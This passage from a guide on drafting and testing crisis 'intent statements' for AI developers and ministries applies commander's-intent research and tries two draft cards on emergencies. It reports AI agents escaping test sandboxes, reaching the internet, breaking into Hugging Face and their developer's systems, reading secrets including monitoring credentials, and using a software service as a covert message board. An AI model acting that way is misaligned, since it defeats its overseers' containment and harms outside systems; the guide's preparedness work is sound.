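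Shattuck also had no comparison group that responded to the same reports without an intent statement, so the 34% could be a poor result or a large improvement on what the officers would have done unaided.

### Stewart's objection

Suppose the chief executive expects the engineer to cut the network link. The engineer instead slows it so much that the rest of the file would take a week to leave, while the hospitals' small requests still get through. This would be a mismatch in Shattuck's stricter count, although the chief executive would probably be delighted.

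Stewart objects to the whole study because Shattuck asked whether each response agreed with the action the battalion commander had predicted, while an intent is supposed to leave room for several good actions. The three responses that battalion commanders accepted because the officers were "thinking along the right lines" support Stewart's view, since the commanders apparently recognised them as within their intent. Counting those three as successes raises the stricter figure to 14 out of 32. Nobody knows how many of the 15 mismatches were also within the intent. If all of them were, the total would be 29, so the success rate on Stewart's criterion could be anywhere from 44% to 91%.

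That range is too wide to say whether the battalions did badly. But Shattuck's criterion has some merit because, as Stewart acknowledges, commanders coordinate more easily when they can predict one another. At a developer, it matters little which of several safe methods the engineer uses to stop a transfer, unless another team is sending a shutdown command over the same link. Leaders should therefore judge most answers by whether they would have accepted them, and insist on agreement only where two teams might interfere with each other.

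### Values work better than instructions

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, compared two kinds of intent statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. One kind specified the actions the commander preferred, and the other gave the values by which to rank actions. When missions changed unexpectedly, commanders and subordinates agreed more about which actions were best if the statement gave values.

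This is the most useful result for anyone drafting a priority rule. "Cut the link if a file is leaving" states a preference for an action, so it is of little use to the engineer if the file is leaving by another route. "We would rather lose a night's service than the weights" still helps then, because it states which outcome matters more. However, the experiment compared one kind of text with another, so it doesn't show how much either would help compared with having no text.

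To measure agreement, Winner and colleagues had people rank possible actions and correlated the rankings. A standard way to do this is Spearman's formula,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of actions and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that an action receives. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Suppose the chief executive ranks four actions for the file transfer in this order: cut the link, suspend the agent's account, keep calling, wipe the machine. An engineer who swaps the top two scores 0.8. An engineer who swaps the bottom two also scores 0.8.

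The engineer who would stop at the account is more worrying, because doing so could lose the weights. The other engineer disagrees only about actions that nobody should choose. A company that uses rankings should check what each person put first, and whether anyone ranked a forbidden action above a permitted one, before it looks at the correlation.

### Cheaper ways to measure understanding

Stewart's chapter in Stouffer and Farley reviews several other methods developed by 2007. In one, Peter Murphy asked Australian brigade commanders and their subordinates to rank four possible reactions to each one-sentence scenario. In one scenario, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but disagreed with their commander. A company that checked only whether its engineers agreed with one another would have counted that result as a success.

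Andrew Leggatt used true-or-false statements in a multinational headquarters exercise. Each day for four days, more than 100 participants read six statements, decided whether each fitted the commander's intent and rated their confidence. Philip Farrell analysed the results and found that participants were 70% accurate, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

Leggatt's breakdown of the results is more useful to a developer than the average. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better because they rejected more of the false statements. All the teams were about equally good at recognising true ones. This fits Stewart's suggestion that recognising what a commander would reject depends on implicit intent. An engineer several levels below the chief executive has had little chance to absorb that intent. Participants in countries where English is not the main language also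 did worse but were no less confident, so a company with on-call staff in several countries can't rely on them to say when they have misunderstood.

Geoffrey Hone and colleagues proposed an even simpler check, though they had not yet tried it. The senior commander reads the subordinates' orders and answers one question: "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" This fits Stewart's criterion because many different sets of orders could pass. But the result also depends on how lenient the commander is at the time.

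None of these experiments involved an AI developer or a ministry's duty officers. Shattuck's subjects had to judge terrain and enemy movements, so an engineer who mainly chooses between suspending, isolating and disconnecting might do better, or might do worse after reading only one paragraph during onboarding eight months earlier. The percentages probably don't carry over to these settings, but the unsuccessful readers' habits seem likely to, since people in many jobs wait for more information or stick to the plan.

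### A test for a company or ministry

Shattuck turned the experiment into a training method that any unit could run with a video camera. An executive officer writes three to five surprise reports, the commander and subordinates reason aloud about them in separate recordings, and then everyone watches the recordings together. Shattuck expected dramatic improvement in units with healthy internal relations, but gave no before-and-after results.

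A developer could run it in an afternoon, with some changes to deal with Stewart's objection and the missing comparison group.

1. Someone who neither wrote the statement nor belongs to the on-call team writes the scenarios. In each one the incident plan should run out while the statement still gives enough guidance. One scenario should be an unexpected success, such as a transfer that stops by itself. Another could have the suspect agent send a plausible explanation and ask the engineer to leave it running.
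2. The chief executive answers alone, on a recording, giving reasons. Before seeing any other answers, the chief executive also lists actions that would be acceptable and actions that would not.
3. The head of security and the chair of the board do the same, separately.
4. Staff answer one at a time, under a realistic time limit and with no way to call a manager. Half have the statement and half don't.
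5. The chief executive judges the answers without knowing who gave them or who had the text.
6. Leaders and staff watch the recordings together and work out where their reasoning diverged.

A ministry would test the minister and the duty officers, and should include an official from another department that might be acting on the same night.

The leaders' own recordings may be the most valuable part. If the chief executive would cut off the hospitals and the head of security would not, there is no point in asking whether the engineer understood the company's intent, because the company doesn't have one yet.

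Otherwise, the remedy depends on the kind of gap.

| What happened | What to change |
|---|---|
| Staff never looked at the statement | Training, and where staff keep the text |
| Staff cited a sentence and chose something the leaders reject | That sentence |
| Staff agreed with one another but not with the leader | The text, because they probably read it correctly and the leader meant something else |
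| Two people used one word in different senses | Define the word or drop it |
| Staff kept waiting for more information | The default action |
| Staff chose well but lacked the access to act | The access rules |

In the scenario where the transfer stops by itself, the chief executive expects the engineer to isolate the agent's machine and leave the link up. One engineer cuts the link anyway, quoting the priority on weights, and another closes the alert and goes back to bed because the harm has stopped. Both have an argument, so the leaders might add a sentence such as "If a danger seems to end by itself, isolate its source and treat it as continuing until somebody has checked." They should then test the new sentence on people who did not take part, since everyone who watched the recordings already knows the answer.

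#### How many people it takes

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how much the statement helps. Suppose 14 of 20 people who have the text give acceptable answers, compared with 8 of 20 people who don't have it. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 60 points.

Testing the statement on ten engineers is enough to expose most of the common misreadings, provided the answer to each scenario depends on the sentence being tested. If one reader in five misreads a sentence, the chance that at least one of ten readers will do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With five readers it is 67%.

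The test doesn't reproduce the fear people would feel in a real crisis. No patient will die and nobody will be fired because of a wrong answer, so an engineer who confidently cuts the link in a meeting room might still spend a real crisis making phone calls. Leaders may also say what looks good on the recording, especially if their lawyers expect a court to see it one day. Denis Healey hid his view on nuclear retaliation throughout Britain's exercises, and a chief executive who is privately willing to sacrifice a customer could hide that too.

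### What the companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

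The planning includes trying out worst cases but concentrates on educating members of Congress quickly. The executives want to shape the laws that would follow and assume Democrats would move fast to shut AI down. Curi doesn't report whether anyone rehearses the first night with the executives out of reach. An engineer whose company has prepared a briefing for senators may still not know whether to cut the link.

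OpenAI told Curi that it runs preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't regard those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well run technical drills that they don't discuss with reporters. The Chinese developer Z.ai claims to run one every year.

If OpenAI's description is literal, though, group discussion is a weak way to test an intent statement. Once the most senior person has spoken, everybody else knows the expected answer, and the differences that Shattuck found would never surface. The exercise would still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as finding out that staff don't have the cloud provider's phone number.

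OpenAI does build disagreement into how it reviews training runs. Its September guidelines call for a safety case for each run. A member of another team must then write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). A similar dissenter could review a draft intent statement, looking for any sentence that would justify two opposite actions.

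### How a statement goes out of date

A statement that passes its test in January can fail it in June, even if the wording hasn't changed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the best-documented example of a text becoming outdated in this way.

OpenAI (2023) called the original framework a "living document" but first revised it sixteen months later, in April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after another sixteen months, in August 2026. By then its models had broken into Hugging Face and it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. Most of the text still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

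The main thing that had become outdated was OpenAI's estimate of its own models. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The model that attacked Hugging Face was not under that monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rule such as "watch the dangerous models closely" would still have been sound, but the list of dangerous models was wrong.

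The description of the Critical level lasted better. In September 2026 OpenAI could still apply it to Astra, which can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. So a description of an outcome can stay useful even when guesses about which system will produce it become outdated. Leaders should write an intent statement's purpose and limits in terms of outcomes, and put anything that depends on current capabilities in an annex.

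Laws change as well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois within about a year. A new law seldom changes what leaders want, but it may change whom staff must notify and how fast. New owners or directors may want different things, and may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise to support staff who act in good faith.

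The people and teams named in an intent statement can also disappear. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes. If a statement told the engineer to call that team, even an ordinary reorganisation could leave nobody to answer.

### Dates, triggers and expiry

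OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a convenient guide to what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice call for. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months, and its legal department considers whether developments such as new laws, new capabilities or incidents elsewhere in the industry justify an earlier assessment. For its most capable models under EU rules, the company decides every six months whether to update the risk report. It can skip the update if, for instance, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed.

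These duties cover safety frameworks and model reports, so a company that kept its intent statement as a separate document could presumably let it go out of date without breaking either set of rules.

A yearly review is also slow for this industry. A developer that reviewed its text in May 2026 and then waited a full year would have kept the old wording through the Hugging Face attack, a Critical rating and two training pauses.

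If important changes happen at random times, the average delay before the next scheduled review is half the interval between reviews. Suppose event triggers lead to a revision within two weeks for 70% of these changes, while the other 30% go unaddressed until the next scheduled review.

| Method | Average time with an outdated text |
|---|---|
| Yearly review | 6 months |
| Quarterly review | 1.5 months |
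| Triggers and a yearly review | about 2 months |
| Triggers and a quarterly review | less than 1 month |

With triggers and a yearly review, most of the delay comes from changes that nobody noticed. At least on these figures, a short quarterly check therefore works better than a clever list of triggers backed only by a yearly review.

#### Choosing the triggers

A good trigger is an event that somebody will record anyway. For an intent statement, the following would do:

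- a signer leaves, or a role named in the text disappears
- a model receives a higher risk rating than any before it
- control of the board or the company changes
- a new law changes whom staff must notify
- a hospital or utility starts to depend on a service that staff may cut
- in a drill or a real incident, somebody follows the text and does something the leaders reject.

The trigger "a model behaves in an unexpectedly dangerous way" is more important than any of these but much less reliable. OpenAI's responders saw suspicious activity in June and decided they did not need to stop it, so they would have been unlikely to send the company's safety policy back for revision.

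OpenAI has a promising way to find other triggers. When it accepts the remaining risk from a model, it documents its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Leaders could do the same for an intent statement by listing the assumptions behind it, such as "no hospital depends on this link for more than a night". Anyone who learns that an assumption has failed then knows that the statement needs review. OpenAI's training guidelines are stricter and, according to 卜, require that the discovery of a new flaw that might invalidate a safety case immediately set off a plan to pause every related training run.

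A trigger starts a revision, but finishing it can take weeks. Six weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices. Meanwhile, staff had the old policy and a series of newer announcements. Leaders who can't finish a revision in a few days should issue one dated sentence that overrides the old text on the urgent point, then take longer to revise the rest.

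Anyone on the on-call roster should be able to report a confusing sentence in an intent statement, because on-call staff will find it first. A more restricted process makes sense for a compliance document. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the executives and several department heads may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department oversees the process.

#### Letting the text expire

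With automatic expiry, the statement lapses on a fixed date unless the leaders sign it again. This makes neglect visible, which a missed review does not. Expiry also suits a text that expresses one person's wishes. Britain's letters of last resort follow a similar principle, since each new prime minister replaces them.

If the chief executive forgets to sign and an emergency comes the following night, the engineer has no guidance, no permission to act and no promise of support. An old statement would almost certainly have been better than none.

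Expiry should therefore put pressure on leaders to renew the statement without stopping staff from acting on it. When the date passes, the board gets a notice and has to explain the delay in its minutes, but the statement stays in force until a new one replaces it. It should also stay in force when the chief executive leaves. The board's resolution keeps it valid, and the successor has, say, 30 days to adopt or rewrite it. If leaders have granted any drastic power, such as shutting down a whole data centre, they could let only that power lapse, while staff keep the authority to take narrow, reversible steps.

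### Revising the text without losing its readers

Every revision makes the statement more accurate but leaves staff remembering an outdated version. An engineer working from memory at two in the morning may confidently act on last year's ranking. Anthropic's safety policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, and an employee who thought the earlier promise to pause still applied would have been wrong about a central point.

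The experiments above offer little help here, because they tested people within days or weeks of reading the text and no participant had to forget an old version.

The best compromise is probably to revise the fixed core less often than its annexes. Staff should remember the core, so leaders should change it only when they have changed their minds or when a test shows that people misread it. The annexes can change every week because staff look them up. A quarterly check of the core should usually end with no change. Lawyers and new executives will want to improve the phrasing, but leaders should refuse unless the person asking can describe a situation in which the old phrasing would mislead somebody.

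When the core does change, staff need to know which sentence changed and why. OpenAI publishes a log of material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of an update. That is fast enough for a regulator, but the night shift should hear about a change to the intent statement before it takes effect.

Leggatt's true-or-false statements would make a good routine check, since staff can answer six in a few minutes at the start of an on-call week. At least half should be false, because distant teams did worst on false statements. "The company would delete a model to stop it spreading" is a useful statement to include if the limits reserve deletion for executives. When many people get the same statement wrong soon after a revision, they are probably remembering the old text.

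If a company and a ministry have agreed to use identical sentences in their statements, neither can change them alone. For example, if the company redefines "contained" without telling the ministry, the ministry's statement becomes wrong too.

### Knowing which version is valid

During a crisis, the company's document system may be down, or an intruder may be editing it, so the engineer needs to be able to tell whether a printed card is current without relying on that system.

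The first page of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is marked "Version 2. Last updated: 15th April, 2025". That identifies the document but doesn't show whether a version 3 exists. A card should also carry the date of the next scheduled check. If that date is still ahead, the card is probably current, and if it passed four months ago, the engineer knows to be a little wary of the details.

Staff keep the statement current mainly at the handover between shifts, when the person going off call and the person coming on compare version numbers, destroy any old card and sign for the new one. This means that at least one person knew the right version within the past week or so. In an emergency, two colleagues who can still reach each other by phone can read out their version numbers before they debate what the company wants.

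Forgery is a worse problem than an outdated copy. Someone who wants the transfer to continue could send the engineer a "version 8" with a new sentence forbidding staff to touch the network link, and an AI agent with access to the chat system could write a convincing forgery. The company can attach a digital signature to each version, a code that a computer can check offline against a key stored beforehand. But the engineer would need a laptop that nobody has tampered with to check the signature, and might not have one.

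A more dependable approach is a rule that no new version takes effect during an emergency, however official it looks, unless someone with authority confirms it over a channel that staff already trust. The rule keeps leaders from correcting the text when they most need to, but if they can reach the engineer over a trusted channel, they can simply give an order.

Some people will still have different versions. The company should tell them to follow the latest one that was in circulation before the emergency began, and never to delay an urgent, reversible step while they look for a newer one. If the core changes as rarely as it should, the two cards will usually differ only in a phone number.

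## Two draft statements tried on three emergencies

The two intent statements below are examples written for this reference. One is for an invented frontier AI developer, the other for an invented government department in a country with a prime minister. Each has fewer than 150 words, so it fits on a card. Nobody has tried them on real staff, so the predictions here about how staff would read them are guesses that a scenario test might prove wrong.

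### The developer's statement

The left-hand column, read downwards, is the complete text.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| We build AI that people can control. | This is the purpose. Unlike "benefit humanity", it counts against letting a misbehaving model run. |
| We would rather lose revenue, a launch or our lead than control of a model. | This is the priority rule. It names the lead because staff could otherwise defend the lead as a safety measure. |
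| In order: protect life; contain our models and weights; warn anyone at risk; keep other services running. | These are results, so they still apply when a particular method fails. |
| Take no irreversible step if a reversible one would do. | A frightened engineer may want to delete the model, and then nobody could study it. |
| Hide nothing from the authorities. | Staff can show this to a manager who tells them to keep quiet. |
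| Never attack outside systems with our models, because we could hit bystanders. | The reason helps staff judge cases that the limit doesn't mention. |
| Anyone on call may halt any model. | The most junior reader needs permission as well as guidance. |
| If you are in doubt, assume danger. | This is the default action. The leaders fear a missed danger more than a false alarm. |
| Stop as little as will end the danger. | One bad account is no reason to cut off every hospital. |
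| Wait for us once harm stops spreading, life-saving services work, records are safe and a named official knows. | This is the least acceptable end state, so staff know when they can stop. |
| Leave restarts to us. | By breakfast the launch team will be asking for one. |
| The board will support anyone who follows this in good faith. | An engineer who expects to be fired will keep phoning. |
| Signed: Chief Executive. | Staff already follow this person's decisions. |
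| Expires 30 June 2027, or when replaced if later. | The date presses leaders to renew the text, and staff keep their guidance if the leaders forget. |

### The department's statement

Two sets of RAND exercises shaped the government text. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players wanted to act first to deter China around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted its help within hours if the attacker was a rogue AI. They couldn't do both, so they began looking for "no-regret" steps that would be right whoever was responsible.

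*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet in a scenario where criminals were using an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Their government had funded and praised the model's developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure.

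| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| We keep people alive and essential services running. | This is the purpose, and it counts against dramatic measures that would cut off a hospital. |
| That comes before national advantage, any company's interests and this government's reputation. | The European players faced all three temptations. |
| In order: keep hospitals, water, power and emergency calls working; stop the harm spreading; tell the most exposed what to do; preserve evidence. | Shamir and colleagues found specific advice to the most exposed more useful than broad warnings or silence. |
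| Only the prime minister may shut down power or a national network. | A duty officer has no standing to accept deaths on the public's behalf. |
| Do not publicly blame another state. | A wrong accusation could start a second crisis. |
| Do not enter foreign systems or ask anyone else to. | Without the last five words, an officer could get a company to do it. |
| Duty officers may use any power this department holds, within these limits. | A minister can't grant powers that the department lacks. |
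| If you cannot tell who or what is responsible, take the steps that would be right in every case. | This default action comes from the American players. |
| Wait for me once essential services work or have fallbacks, harm stops spreading and evidence is safe. | Officers can reach this end state without knowing who did it. |
| Give up emergency powers after 72 hours. | Nobody may remember to end them otherwise. |
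| I will answer to parliament for what you do under this. | This is the minister's promise of support. |
| Signed: the Minister. | The minister holds the department's legal powers. |
| Expires 30 June 2027, or when replaced if later. | A new minister should notice that the text is somebody else's. |

### An unreleased model leaves its test environment

The company plans to release its strongest model in nine days. At two in the morning, the on-call engineer gets an alert that one copy of the model has been sending questions to a public chatbot during an information-search test it was supposed to take without internet access. It seems to have done no harm. Stopping the test would delay the release by at least two weeks, and nobody senior answers the phone.

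OpenAI had almost this problem on 20 September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes an agent on an information-search task that got through to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

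The launch date is easy to deal with because the priority rule ranks it below control of the model, so nobody can offer it as a reason to carry on. Sam Altman ranked the two the same way in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes him saying that safety "is more important than any company's momentum", when OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing and expected no profit before 2030. An engineer there could cite the remark, but a quotation in a newsletter doesn't give anyone permission to stop a test.

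If the engineer suspects an escape, the developer's text requires them to pause the test, save the records and tell a named official. It permits a wider halt if the model is found anywhere else. It rules out deleting the model, restarting the test to save the launch, and logging the event as a routine fault.

The duty officer has little to do at first except record the call and ask whether the agent reached anyone else's systems. That question matters because Kahn reports that earlier attacks by OpenAI's agents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia. If there were signs that AI was rapidly accelerating its own development, Wasil and colleagues would want the government to halt that development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. The duty officer could start phoning the experts that night, but the department may have no power to order the halt.

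#### The faulty sentence

Now suppose a different engineer is on call who has seen many broken tests and is sure that this is another. The default action begins "If you are in doubt", so it doesn't apply to this engineer, who lets the test run in good faith and without violating the statement's wording.

OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement on 27 June, when they decided that a suspicious evaluation could continue. About three weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

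The sentence is faulty because its trigger is how the reader feels, and experienced people may feel the least doubt about a kind of failure they have never seen. A better trigger is something the reader can observe.

**Before:** If you are in doubt, assume danger.

**After:** If you are in doubt, or a model uses anything we did not give it, assume danger until another team shows otherwise.

| Situation | Result before | Result after |
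|---|---|---|
| The engineer suspects an escape | The test pauses | The test pauses |
| The engineer is sure that the test is broken | The test runs on | The test pauses |
| The launch manager offers a plausible explanation | The test runs on if the engineer is convinced | The test stays paused until another team has checked |
| Nobody on another team answers | The engineer decides alone | The test stays paused and the launch slips |

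The new sentence is stricter than OpenAI's 30-minute rule because the test stays paused while staff check the alarm. This will interrupt some tests over false alarms. OpenAI reports that by August its stricter security had already caused great cost and delays in its research, so a developer that adopts this sentence should expect complaints.

Readers can still disagree about what "anything we did not give it" covers. OpenAI's agents turned a service for fetching software into a message board. One engineer might say that the company had given them the service, and another that it had given it to them only for fetching software. The new sentence would probably have applied to the June case anyway, because the responders knew that the agents were using the messages to move through the network. It might not have applied to the first few messages in May.

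### An attack through a model that hospitals need

Attackers are using the developer's model through ordinary customer accounts to break into water, telephone and hospital systems. Phones and chat are down, so the engineer and the duty officer can't reach their leaders or each other. Several hospitals use the same model to check drug doses, and network defenders are using it to find and repair the damage.

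| Text | Requires | Permits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Suspending accounts that appear to belong to the attackers, and saving their records | Refusing new customers, and limiting the riskiest functions for everyone except known hospitals and defenders | Halting the whole model while a smaller step might work, and breaking into the attackers' machines |
| Department | Getting hospitals onto fallbacks, and telling the most exposed sites what to do, by radio or messenger if necessary | Using existing powers to stop particular vehicles, robots or data centres | Shutting down the power grid, and naming a guilty country |

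The ban on shutting down the grid would be hard to keep on a night like this. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercise didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and this uncertainty moved them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. The department's text would allow such a limited shutdown.

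Reasonable engineers would disagree if the attackers had taken over a hospital group's own account. One would suspend the account because the attack is killing people, while another would leave it running because patients need their doses checked. Both would be protecting life, which is the first priority, and "assume danger" doesn't help them choose, because both options are dangerous.

It would help to know whether the attackers have another model. In the second half of the exercise by Shamir and colleagues, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and publicly downloadable weights, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. If the attackers can switch to a model like that, suspending the hospital's account slows them only briefly, while the hospital loses its dose checks altogether. The threshold calculation hardly ever justifies a halt that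 averts so little harm. But an engineer with no working phone may not know what else the attackers have.

The duty officer has a similar problem with the steps that "would be right in every case". The American players' no-regret list included isolating data centres that might be compromised. Here one of those data centres runs the model that the hospitals depend on. An officer who knows this will leave it connected, because hospitals come first, but one who doesn't will cut it off while the engineer is working to keep it available. The officer and the engineer will both have followed their instructions. The department needs a list of which hospitals depend on which data centres. Shamir and colleagues found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they couldn't decide during the crisis what to protect first.

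### A stolen model and a forbidden request

In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a foreign state steals a powerful model, probably with help from someone inside the company. The developer had been planning to stop work on the model until better safeguards were ready. The government has few options after the theft, so Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention.

Suppose the theft has already happened. At three in the morning, an official from the country's intelligence agency calls the engineer. The stolen copy is on a rented server abroad, and the thieves will move it within the hour. The agency has no tool that could break into the server in time, but the company's strongest model probably could. The official asks the engineer to use the model to delete the copy. A government could plausibly want this, since Wasil and colleagues list disrupting a suspected attacker's operations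 among the ways a government might prevent a theft.

The developer's text excludes this step, and an official can't waive a company's limit over the phone. The text requires the engineer to close any route the thieves could still use, save the records and warn the cloud providers. It permits giving the agency every address and log it asks for, and asking the company that rents out the server to switch it off. (The engineer should first call the agency back on a published number, with a colleague from another team listening, because a thief with inside help could stage such a call.)

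The department's text forbids its own officers to make the request, but it doesn't bind the caller, who works for an agency under a different minister. Only the prime minister could set the same limit for both organisations.

The official might then offer to have the agency's staff run the model. One engineer would refuse, since it would still be the company's model attacking an outside system. Another would reply that the limit applies only to the company's employees, and that the agency has legal authority for such operations. The reason given for the limit supports refusing, because the risk to bystanders is the same whoever gives the command. The sentence about authority strengthens that case, since it allows anyone on call to halt a model and nothing in the text allows them to lend one out.

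#### Requests and orders

The official might also stop asking and issue an order. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) reports that officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw its new model, Fable 5, voluntarily. Then the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 offline the same day, under protest. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said that the directive didn't specify the security concerns, and that a power to block unsafe models should follow a transparent process set out in law.

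Anthropic's leaders made that decision, presumably with lawyers available. The draft doesn't cover orders, so two engineers could disagree about whether a binding order overrides a limit. Separating orders to stop something from orders to do something would help. Night staff can usually obey an order to stop, since they are already allowed to halt any model and the leaders can reverse the halt later. Fable 5 came back after the company and the government negotiated commitments, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts. Nobody can undo an attack on the wrong server, so an order to attack should go to an executive and a lawyer, even if the copy gets away in the meantime.

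An order to stop can still interfere with the response. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the June directive barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's own employees. If the engineer on call that night is a foreign national, a similar order would shut them out of the model they are trying to contain. A duty officer should ask who is on shift before passing on such an order.

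### What no wording could settle

In these three trials, the engineer knew which emergency it was. In a real one, a large file leaving the network could be an escape or a theft. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise with this kind of confusion, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab and later saw signs of foreign interference. Under both drafts, staff take the same first steps either way: they pause the narrowest thing, save the records and tell an official. Later choices depend on which emergency it is, because in a theft with inside help, the colleague who offers to check the alarm may be the thief.

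A statement also can't supply missing facts. The European officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Better wording wouldn't have helped them check whether the developer was right.

An intent statement also can't make people agree about whose lives to risk. The chief executive could write "keep hospitals connected even if the attack continues", and most engineers would probably comply. Some would still think the instruction was wrong, and one of them might be on call when the attack is killing people somewhere else.

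Legislatures and courts should resolve conflicts between a company's limits and a government's orders, but in the United States they have left much of this unsettled. Spencer Fane notes that by the end of August, the administration had missed its own deadline for building the framework meant to prevent such crises.

Finally, leaders can't make staff believe a written promise that the board will support anyone who acts in good faith. Staff will judge that promise by what happens to the first engineer who delays a launch over a false alarm.
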